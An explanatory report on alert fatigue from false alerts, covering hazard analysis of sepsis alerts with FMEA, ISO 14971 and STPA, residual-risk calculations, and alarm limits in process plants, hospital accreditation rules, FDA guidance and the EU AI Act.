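*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to military technology in the 1940s. A team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and what would happen as a result. In a common version, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effect is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and usually starts with the failures that have the highest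 numbers. The ratings in this table are illustrative.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises a false sepsis alert | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |
| Doctor overlooks sepsis, and staff respond to alerts | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Doctor overlooks sepsis, and staff mostly ignore alerts | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

A single false alert looks minor because it takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the nurse can often recognise it by examining the patient. A team working down a list of hazards would leave it until last.

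But the detection rating of 3 for overlooked sepsis is valid only if staff respond to alerts. If they have learned to ignore alerts because of false ones, overlooked sepsis becomes much harder to detect. Its risk priority number rises from 108 to 252, even though doctors overlook sepsis no more often than before.

A team can account for alert burden by adding "staff stop responding to alerts" as a separate failure, with false alerts as its cause. The usual form doesn't prompt this, because each row covers only one failure. The scores are also only a rough guide, since a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4.

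### From false alerts to harm under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a guide to applying the standard to machine learning, follows the same steps. The manufacturer identifies and estimates the risks, decides which are acceptable, adds safeguards, evaluates the residual risk, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. The guide, published in June 2026, does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

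The standard defines "hazard" more narrowly, as the source of harm. A "hazardous situation" is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, which would include a patient's sepsis going untreated. An earlier guide, *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), has tables of example hazards, hazardous situations, harms and safeguards. For a sepsis system, false alerts could lead to harm in at least two ways.

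| Step | Staff stop responding | Staff treat the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Many false alerts | One false alert |
| Sequence of events | Nurses get used to dismissing alerts, and one dismisses a true alert | A doctor believes the alert and orders antibiotics |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with sepsis goes untreated | A patient without an infection takes antibiotics |
| Harm | Organ failure or death | An allergic reaction or a gut infection |

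Analysts can foresee unnecessary treatment more easily than harm from ignored alerts, because unnecessary treatment affects the same patient as the false alert. When false alerts lead nurses to ignore the system, the harm falls on a different patient, who may arrive months later. An analyst who reviews each false alert separately could find that none of them hurt anyone, even if together they led to a death.

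False alerts can make untreated sepsis more likely, though not more severe. An analyst who records wasted time as the only harm of a false alert will therefore underestimate the risk, even if they count the false alerts accurately.

ISO 14971 also ranks safeguards. Manufacturers should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and use warnings and training only for the risks that remain. This ranking puts reducing the share of false alerts near the top and telling nurses not to ignore alerts near the bottom. The standard requires manufacturers to check whether a safeguard creates new risks, which is especially relevant to alerts because manufacturers often add them as safeguards against other problems.

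### How STPA explains a dismissed true alert

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA looks for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. A dismissed true alert can be such an interaction, because the software raises the alert as designed and the nurse makes a reasonable guess based on earlier alerts.

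Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the steps of a hazard analysis in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what directs whom and what information comes back.

In a hospital with a sepsis alert, one team sets the threshold, the software alerts a nurse, the nurse notifies a physician and the physician orders treatment. STPA treats each of them as a controller that acts on a representation of the situation, called a process model. The nurse's process model includes a belief about how often alerts are true.

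Next, analysts look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. Analysts then write scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen, and constraints that would prevent it. For the sepsis alert, one set might read:

| Part of the analysis | Sepsis alert |
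|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The nurse does not notify the physician when an alert is true and the patient has untreated sepsis. |
| Causal scenario | The nurse sees the alert in time. Six out of seven earlier alerts were false, so the nurse assumes this one is too and dismisses it without examining the patient. |
| Constraint | In every three-month period, at least 25% of flagged patients must have sepsis, and the system must still flag at least 60% of patients with sepsis. |

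The numbers in the constraint are examples, but a hospital could test them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* notes that analysts can write STPA's safety requirements in a testable form. A requirement such as "the system must avoid alert fatigue" would not be testable. The minimum sensitivity matters because a hospital could otherwise meet the PPV limit by raising the threshold until the system missed most cases.

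A testable constraint must also define how to calculate PPV. Tests of the Epic model showed that PPV depends heavily on the counting method, so the same software could meet a 25% limit under one definition and fail badly under another. The example above counts patients, but it should also set a time limit for sepsis to begin.

Small wards may not have enough alerts for a reliable test. If the true PPV is 25%, a ward with 20 alerts will have five true ones on average, but about 9% of the time it will have two or fewer by chance. With 200 alerts, the measured PPV will usually be between 19% and 31%. A hospital might therefore combine several wards or test over a longer period.

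A PPV limit is also an indirect safeguard, because it assumes that nurses will keep responding if a quarter of alerts are true. The hospital could limit alerts per nurse as well, or require staff to act on at least 90% of true alerts within an hour. A response requirement is closer to what matters for patients, but managers might try to meet it by pressuring nurses instead of improving the alerts.

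Writing out the scenario also helps analysts avoid blaming alert fatigue for failures that have other causes. The nurse may never have seen the alert, or may have notified the physician but the message did not arrive. Reducing false alerts would do little to fix a paging system that loses messages. Thomas and colleagues group scenarios by whether the problem is in the controller's decision, the information it receives, the path its instruction takes or the process it controls.

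STPA doesn't normally estimate how likely each scenario is, which makes it useful before a system goes live, when nobody knows how staff will respond. But it can't show whether distrust of alerts would harm more patients than lost messages, so the hospital needs numerical estimates to compare them.

### How residual risk depends on response

In the worked example, 400 of 10,000 patients have sepsis and the system flags 320 of them. The number of cases that staff don't act on through the alert is:

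cases not acted on = sepsis cases × (1 − sensitivity × response rate to true alerts)

| | 95% response | 50% response |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 80 | 80 |
| True alerts that staff don't act on | 16 | 160 |
| Total not acted on through the alert | 96 | 240 |
| Total still missed if staff find half of these unaided | 48 | 120 |

If a hospital assumes that staff will act on 95% of true alerts but they act on only 50%, it will underestimate the number of unaddressed cases by 144. Retesting the software would not reveal the mistake, because its sensitivity is 80% either way.

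Staff may notice sepsis without an alert, so not all of these patients go untreated. If staff would find half of all cases unaided, 200 of the 400 would go unnoticed without the system. With it, 48 would go unnoticed at a 95% response rate and 120 at a 50% response rate. The alert would help about half as much at the lower rate.

The calculation assumes that the system doesn't make staff worse at finding sepsis unaided. But staff might look less carefully at patients without an alert, or feel reassured after dismissing one. At a 50% response rate, if staff found fewer than one in six of the 240 remaining patients unaided, they would miss more than 200 cases and the hospital would do better without the system.

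The number of cases not acted on also depends on what counts as a response. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians evaluated 89% of patients flagged by TREWS, but when they evaluated an alert for a patient who had sepsis, they confirmed it 71% of the time. If they evaluated true alerts as often as false ones, they confirmed about 63% of all true alerts. In the worked example, clinicians would fail to act on 115 cases at a response rate of 89%, and on 198 at 63%. Some patients whose alerts were dismissed still received antibiotics soon afterwards, so 63% may be too low.

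Hospitals have to assume a response rate before a system goes live, perhaps based on a simulation or a short pilot. It is a mistake to treat that rate as fixed when the number or quality of alerts changes. As the comparison of two thresholds showed, staff can act on fewer true alerts when the setting is more sensitive.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes how a team overestimated the performance of an earlier rule-based tool in an emergency department. The tool raised so many false alerts that clinicians disengaged. The team chose the next system's threshold partly to avoid alert fatigue, although this meant a sensitivity of 76% instead of the planned 80%.

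In the worked example, an analysis that assumed a fixed response rate would have favoured the more sensitive system. At a 95% response rate, 80% sensitivity leaves 96 cases unaddressed and 76% sensitivity leaves 111. But if the more sensitive system lowered the response rate to 90%, it would leave 112. A drop of about five percentage points in the response rate would therefore cancel out the four-point gain in sensitivity.

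Analysts can instead work backwards from the number of missed cases the hospital will accept. If it will accept at most 100 cases not acted on through the alert, staff have to act on at least 300 of the 320 true alerts, or about 94%. The hospital can check this figure once the system is live. If nobody believes that staff will respond that often, the hospital needs a better system or another safeguard.

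### Published analyses

Air traffic engineers have identified false alerts as a hazard since at least 2010. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists "excessive false / nuisance alerts" from a conformance monitor, software that checks whether aircraft are keeping to their planned routes. The paper's sources include a 2010 assessment of hazards in the US air traffic modernisation programme.

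NLR links three human errors to these alerts. A controller may ignore a true alert and leave the aircraft's path uncorrected, fail to check whether an alert is valid, or rely so much on the software that they miss a deviation when there is no alert.

Frequent false alerts could plausibly lead controllers to ignore a true one, although the US radar records described earlier showed no clear cry-wolf effect. It is less obvious why false alerts would make controllers rely more on silence, meaning that they assume all is well when no alert sounds. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alerts seemed to make people rely on silence less. Over-reliance is a danger of alerting systems in general, but it probably has a different cause, such as a long period in which the system misses nothing.

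Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a clinical model that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. They identified 12 unsafe control actions in its clinical use, including raising a false alarm, raising an alarm too late and issuing too many alerts. In one scenario, the software doesn't take enough account of context, so clinicians receive frequent false or low-value alarms. They start to ignore the alarms or switch them off, and then miss a true one.

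They also drew two control structures, one for a hospital that lets physicians choose whether to use the system and one for a hospital that requires them to use it. If physicians must respond, the software partly directs their work. A hospital might require responses to keep physicians from ignoring alerts, but this could increase the time they lose to false ones.

The sepsis analysis is a prediction about how alarm fatigue could develop. The model was running silently, so no clinicians were responding to it, and the researchers relied on published articles and conversations with two experts who had helped build the model. Their guideline stops before the step of writing safety requirements, so it gives hospitals no testable limit on false alerts.

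Thomas and colleagues did a larger analysis for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans. One unsafe control action in the analysis is a clinician giving a treatment known to interact badly with the patient's condition. In one scenario, the clinician receives so many alerts that dismissing them has become a habit. In another, the alert about a serious interaction looks the same as alerts about trivial ones.

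Their analysis also includes learned distrust, in which a clinician fails to order a recommended test because earlier updates produced incorrect alerts and the clinician no longer believes the alerts. Overload and distrust may look the same in an override log, but reducing alerts may not be enough for a clinician who distrusts the system and needs to see it be right for some time.

The researchers then looked at why the VA had not removed its less useful alerts. Only three or four people managed its roughly 4,000 rules. The VA had data on how often each rule fired and how often clinicians overrode it, but nobody had the job of monitoring it. Most rules had no formal clinical owner responsible for checking whether they still helped patients.

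Because Thomas and colleagues drew the whole control structure, including the people who write and maintain the rules, they could recommend that the VA give each rule an owner and hire enough staff to monitor the alerts. An analysis that stopped at the clinician might recommend more training instead.

*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the VA's software raised 10 million alerts in 30 days. Clinicians overrode 85% or 92% of alerts, depending on the data source. In their slides, the researchers treat these rates as the share of alerts that are false or need no action, which leaves 8% to 15% as true alerts.

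The data don't support a claim that strong. Some overridden alerts may have deserved a response, and the 92% figure counts an alert as overridden even if its only button was "OK". A handful of rules accounted for much of the 85% figure, and several of them concerned business processes, not patient care.

*Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) lists a false alarm in a nuclear plant as a hazard, because an operator might believe it and shut down the reactor unnecessarily. Such a shutdown is comparable to giving a patient unneeded antibiotics. AHRQ's *A system safety approach to assessing risks in the sepsis treatment process* summarises an STPA of sepsis care for children that produced 54 safety recommendations, mostly about organisational matters such as communication and culture.

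Published hazard analyses of alert burden in security operations centres seem to be rarer. STPA could still be useful there, as the Target breach illustrates. The unsafe control action would be an analyst not isolating a server when a malware alert is true. The analyst might believe the alert is false, think another team is handling it, or lack the authority to disconnect the server.

A company could prevent all three of these without knowing which one happened at Target. It could limit false alerts, give each urgent alert to a named analyst and let that analyst disconnect a server without further approval. Unlike an analysis of a hospital's sepsis alerts, a security analysis would also have to consider that attackers can deliberately set off false alerts to hide an intrusion.

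### Burden from several systems

Hazard analyses often cover only one system. Rismani and colleagues modelled a single sepsis alarm. The reactor analysis covers only the components of one indication and alarm system. The VA analysis covers thousands of rules and identifies several alerts appearing at once as an unsafe control action. However, it covers only one health record system and the people who use and maintain it, and does not include alarms from other equipment, such as bedside monitors.

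Those alarms can far outnumber the alerts under analysis. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites an estimate that devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day. At that rate, a nurse caring for two patients for 12 hours would hear about 820 alarms, more than one a minute. The paper also cites earlier studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical action. COMPOSER's 1.65 alerts per nurse per month in San Diego emergency departments would barely change the total, but nurses might respond differently to a new sepsis alert if they already ignored most other alarms.

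Alert burden depends on how long alerts take to handle as well as how many there are, because some take a second to silence and others take half an hour to investigate. Suppose six systems each require 20 minutes of a nurse's time in a 12-hour shift. Analysts who assess each system separately might find 20 minutes acceptable, although together the systems take up two hours. A hospital can estimate the combined burden by multiplying the number of alerts from each system by the average time they take and adding the results. This estimate leaves out the time a nurse needs to return to an interrupted task.

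Separate analyses can also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose a patient with sepsis sets off both a sepsis alert and a general deterioration alert, and staff ignore 20% of each. If staff responded to each alert independently, they would ignore both 4% of the time. But if the same overloaded nurse receives both alerts, the nurse may ignore both up to 20% of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one problem disables several safeguards at once.

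NLR lists the growing number of warning systems as a potential hazard, since they could overwhelm controllers during busy periods. It also lists the failure to decide in advance which alerts should take priority. A controller or nurse who gets two urgent alerts at once needs to know which to answer first, but the developer of each system may have designed its alert to be answered immediately.

A manufacturer can't fully analyse this combined burden because it doesn't know what else each hospital has installed. The hospital is better placed to do so. MIT's *A Safety Management System for Health* (2025) warns that a change intended to make one part of a system safer can affect other parts, and recommends defining how systems at the same level interact. A hospital could keep one list of every system that alerts each group of staff and review it before adding another.

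### When to revise the analysis

Reasons to revise a hazard analysis before any harm appears include a new alert threshold, a retrained model, another alerting system and fewer staff on a ward. Rismani and colleagues recommend updating the analysis when the control structure changes, and warn that retraining an AI system or using it more widely can make its existing safeguards inadequate.

Other changes show up only in data from the field. A hospital could decide in advance which of these would make it revise the analysis:

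| Measurement | Reason to revise the analysis |
|---|---|
| Response to true alerts | The rate falls below what the analysis assumed |
| PPV and sensitivity | Either falls below its limit |
| Alerts per member of staff, and time spent on them | The combined burden from all systems rises above its limit |
| Causes of false alerts | One harmless cause accounts for many of them |
| Patient harm and near misses | Someone dismissed or never saw a true alert |
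| Staff reports | Staff say they are ignoring alerts or have found ways to turn them off |

The share of true alerts that staff act on is the most direct measure, but it takes time to collect because reviewers have to find out which patients had sepsis. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and has 320 true alerts, as in the worked example, or about 27 a month. If staff act on 95% of them, one or two a month will usually go unanswered. The hospital could revise the analysis whenever five or more go unanswered in a month.

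If the response rate stayed at 95%, chance alone would trigger a revision about once every eight years. If it fell to 50%, the hospital would almost certainly notice within a month. A fall to 80% would trigger a revision in about two months out of three. These figures assume that responses are independent. If missed responses cluster in a single bad shift, that shift could also trigger a revision, though it might still be worth investigating.

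Alert volume is quicker to measure and can change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. EHRIntelligence reports that the number of alerts rose by 43% while the hospitals had fewer patients, so alerts per patient rose even more. The researchers say the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, but also that accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. A PPV limit alone would miss disruption caused by accurate alerts.

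Identifying what causes false alerts can reveal a simple way to reduce them. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined alerts in the children's intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan. The alerts appeared more than twice as often as desirable, and routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of them. If the software could recognise those treatments, the hospital might remove these alerts without raising the threshold for all patients.

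In the same unit, an alert kept reappearing until the nurse completed a second screening form. A nurse who skipped the form to save time would get more alerts, which could worsen alert fatigue over time and make the nurse more likely to skip the form again. A hospital that counted only total alerts might attribute the whole increase to the model, when part of it came from how staff responded to earlier alerts.

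Hospitals can't rely on staff to report every such problem. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues in which 83% of chief medical information officers had learned of malfunctions in their alerting software from users, while only 21% had found them by reviewing reports on the software's performance. People may report an alert that keeps appearing, but they are less likely to notice one that has stopped or to report a true alert that they dismissed.

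To detect alert fatigue, a hospital also needs to keep enough data to compare months or years and to tell whether the alerts or the patients have changed. At the VA, detailed logs of how the rules ran were available for only 30 days, which made older problems hard to investigate.

The revised analysis should use the measured response rate instead of the assumed one. If staff act on 80% of true alerts rather than 95%, the number of cases not acted on through the alert rises from 96 to 144. A hospital that had agreed to accept at most 100 such cases would have to improve the alerts, add another safeguard or reconsider whether to keep the system.

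## What limits on alert load do standards and regulators set?

The best-known numerical limits on alert load come from process plants such as oil refineries, where a control-room operator supervises many measurements. The Joint Commission's alarm rules for US hospitals and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, set no such limits.

### Alarm targets in process plants

In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the UK safety regulator HSE, says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms alone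 might therefore not have prevented the accident.

The alarms in such an emergency may nearly all be true, because one fault can push many measurements past their limits. Plants therefore limit how many alarms an operator receives, true or not.

Three documents contain the usual targets. EEMUA 191 is a guideline that an association of equipment users first published in 1999, ISA-18.2 is a US standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is an international standard. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering explains that plants often copy their targets directly from these documents, and commonly add their own "action limits" for when something has to change. The automation company Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives typical values:

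| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per operator per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Average alarms per operator per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the 10 most frequent sources | under 1% to 5% | over 20% |

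The first three rows give the same limit in different units, since two alarms every 10 minutes is 12 an hour and 288 a day. According to ABB, another automation company, EEMUA 191 sets a stricter limit of less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. If the Milford Haven operators shared their alarms equally, each had about 125 in 10 minutes.

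ABB explains that these limits reflect how much information an operator can process, because an overloaded operator may ignore the whole alarm system. An operator who receives two alarms in 10 minutes has five minutes for each, while one who receives 10 alarms in that time has one minute for each.

The separate limit on busy periods is necessary because alarms cluster. If alarms arrived independently at an average of two per 10 minutes, a 10-minute period with more than 10 would occur only about once every two years. The 1% target allows about 10 such periods a week.

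### How plants decide which alarms to keep

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. In rationalisation, engineers check each alarm against this kind of definition. They work out what the operator should do, what would happen if the operator didn't act, and how much time there is. If the operator has nothing to do, the engineers remove the alarm or show the information another way. They give the highest priority to alarms with serious consequences and little time to respond.

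Many medical and air traffic alerts would fail this test. Some VA alerts had only an "OK" button, and many conflict alerts appeared after the controller had already told a pilot to turn.

Alarm priorities can become inflated over time. In a thesis on one company's alarms, Hills found that the share marked high priority averaged five to six times the limit in the standards. With a limit of 5%, that would be 25% to 30% of alarms, which would make the label much less useful for deciding what to do first. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), ISA-18.2 treats alarm management as continuous work rather than a one-off clean-up.

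The targets can also be hard to reach. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), a plant may have to cut its alarms by an order of magnitude to meet EEMUA 191, and organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what is happening in the plant.

Operators may ignore alarms even when the alarm rate is moderate. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which averaged 300 to 400 a day. That is above Emerson's target of 288 but below its action limit of 432, so a plant using this limit today might not have to change anything. Some periods were much worse than the average, including one incident with 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute.

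### Hospital alarm rules

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to have a process for managing alarms. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require each hospital to identify its most important alarm signals, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether each signal is necessary or just adds to noise and alarm fatigue. Hospitals must also have written policies on alarm settings, who can change them or switch alarms off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms.

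The alarm rule sets no maximum number of alarms and no minimum share that must be true. It also doesn't require hospitals to measure alarms or set goals for them, though the same document requires both for patient flow. A hospital could therefore have all the required policies while its nurses still hear an alarm every minute.

A related rule requires written criteria for the early warning signs that a patient is getting worse, and for how staff should respond. This may add to the burden, because a hospital that turns these criteria into automatic alerts has more alerts to manage.

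Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released* describes an earlier version of the alarm rule, which took effect in two phases, in 2014 and 2016. The first phase required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms.

Another standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarms built into medical equipment such as bedside monitors. Manufacturers rank each alarm condition as high, medium or low priority, based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and the alarm's sounds and lights reflect that ranking. Plants set priorities similarly, but a plant can rank all of an operator's alarms together, whereas each device manufacturer ranks only its own.

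### FDA guidance on decision support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on which software for health professionals is exempt. The software has to meet four criteria, none of which concerns the number of alerts:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
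- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA treats medication and sepsis alerts differently under these criteria. It lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of software that can be exempt. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, classifies software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the clinician has too little time to review how the software reached it. The FDA therefore might not regulate drug interaction alerts as devices, although clinicians override about 80% of them.

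Classifying sepsis software as a device doesn't limit its alerts either. The guidance leaves the requirements for such devices to other FDA rules and documents. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard described earlier, manufacturers decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

The human error the guidance discusses is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A clinician may follow incorrect advice (too much compliance) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (too much reliance). Alert fatigue, by contrast, leads to too little compliance. The FDA warns against information overload in how software explains its recommendations, not in how many alerts it raises.

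### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The article sets no limit on alerts and no minimum PPV. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that raises an alert every minute, but would have to decide case by case how many alerts are too many. The right to override offers little protection against fatigue, since tired staff already override too many true alerts.

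Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the EU AI Act's amended *Article 113*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

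The rules for medical AI could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing most AI medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* (2026) points out that the EU's medical device regulation has no human oversight requirement of its own, so it was unclear whether these devices would still be subject to one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, did not adopt the proposal in their May 2026 agreement on AI rules.

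A separate revision of the device regulation has yet to resolve the question. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) says the revision is expected to settle how the two sets of rules fit together. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament will vote on the revision in December 2026.

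Article 14 will probably not cover most tools in security operations centres. AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text says components used only for cybersecurity don't qualify.

### Using plant limits for AI alerts

The next table compares three of the alert burdens described earlier with the plant target of 12 an hour. The security figure assumes an eight-hour day, and the San Diego figure assumes 150 working hours a month.

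| Setting | Alerts per person per hour | Compared with the plant target |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois security analyst, if all nine worked every day | about 190 | 16 times as many |
| Intensive care nurse with two patients, all device alarms | about 68 | almost 6 times as many |
| San Diego emergency nurse, COMPOSER sepsis alerts only | about 0.01 | about a thousandth |

The intensive care nurse's average works out to about 11 alarms every 10 minutes. IChemE gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate too high for an operator to manage, so the nurse's average would count as a flood. The comparison is reasonable because many bedside alarms, like plant alarms, need a response within minutes.

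The plant target is less useful for alerts that take longer to handle. Wu and colleagues estimated that a security team of ten can process about 300 alerts a day, or 30 per analyst. Under that target, each analyst could receive 96 in an eight-hour shift, more than three times as many.

The gap is larger for sepsis. Suppose a nurse needs 15 minutes to examine a flagged patient and can spend a tenth of a 12-hour shift on sepsis alerts. The nurse could handle about five alerts per shift, while the plant target would allow 144.

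The definition of a flood also depends on how quickly someone has to respond. If a hospital wants a nurse to check every sepsis alert within an hour, and each check takes 15 minutes, the nurse can handle four alerts that arrive together. A fifth would be late even if no other alerts came that day, so a flood for this nurse is more than four alerts in an hour.

A limit on the number of alerts also doesn't account for how many are true. The West African air traffic controllers had only about one conflict alert a day, well within any plant limit, but almost all were false and some controllers suppressed them. In the chemical plant experiments, students who could check alarms quickly and had little other work kept checking them, even though most were false and they came far more often than plant targets allow.

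An alert system therefore needs limits on PPV and handling time as well as on the number of alerts, and a minimum sensitivity like the one in the hazard analysis example.

Learned models are also harder to rationalise than plant alarms. A plant can remove hundreds of useless alarms without changing the important ones, but raising the threshold on a hospital's single sepsis score removes true alerts as well as false ones. In the worked example, cutting alerts to a tenth would leave 224. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the Epic model's alerts were true. If the same limit applied here, the 224 alerts would identify at most 112 of the 400 patients with sepsis, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 28% or less.

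Plant methods fit medication and security alerts better, since these often come from separate written rules. The VA could review its roughly 4,000 rules one at a time and remove those that call for no action. A limit on the most frequent alarms could also help, such as Emerson's action limit, which applies when the top ten sources produce more than 20% of alarms. In the company network that Uetz and colleagues described, six rules produced all 15,060 of one tool's alerts in a week. Under such a limit, the security team would start with those six rules, though someone would still have to check whether any of their alerts were true before switching a rule off.
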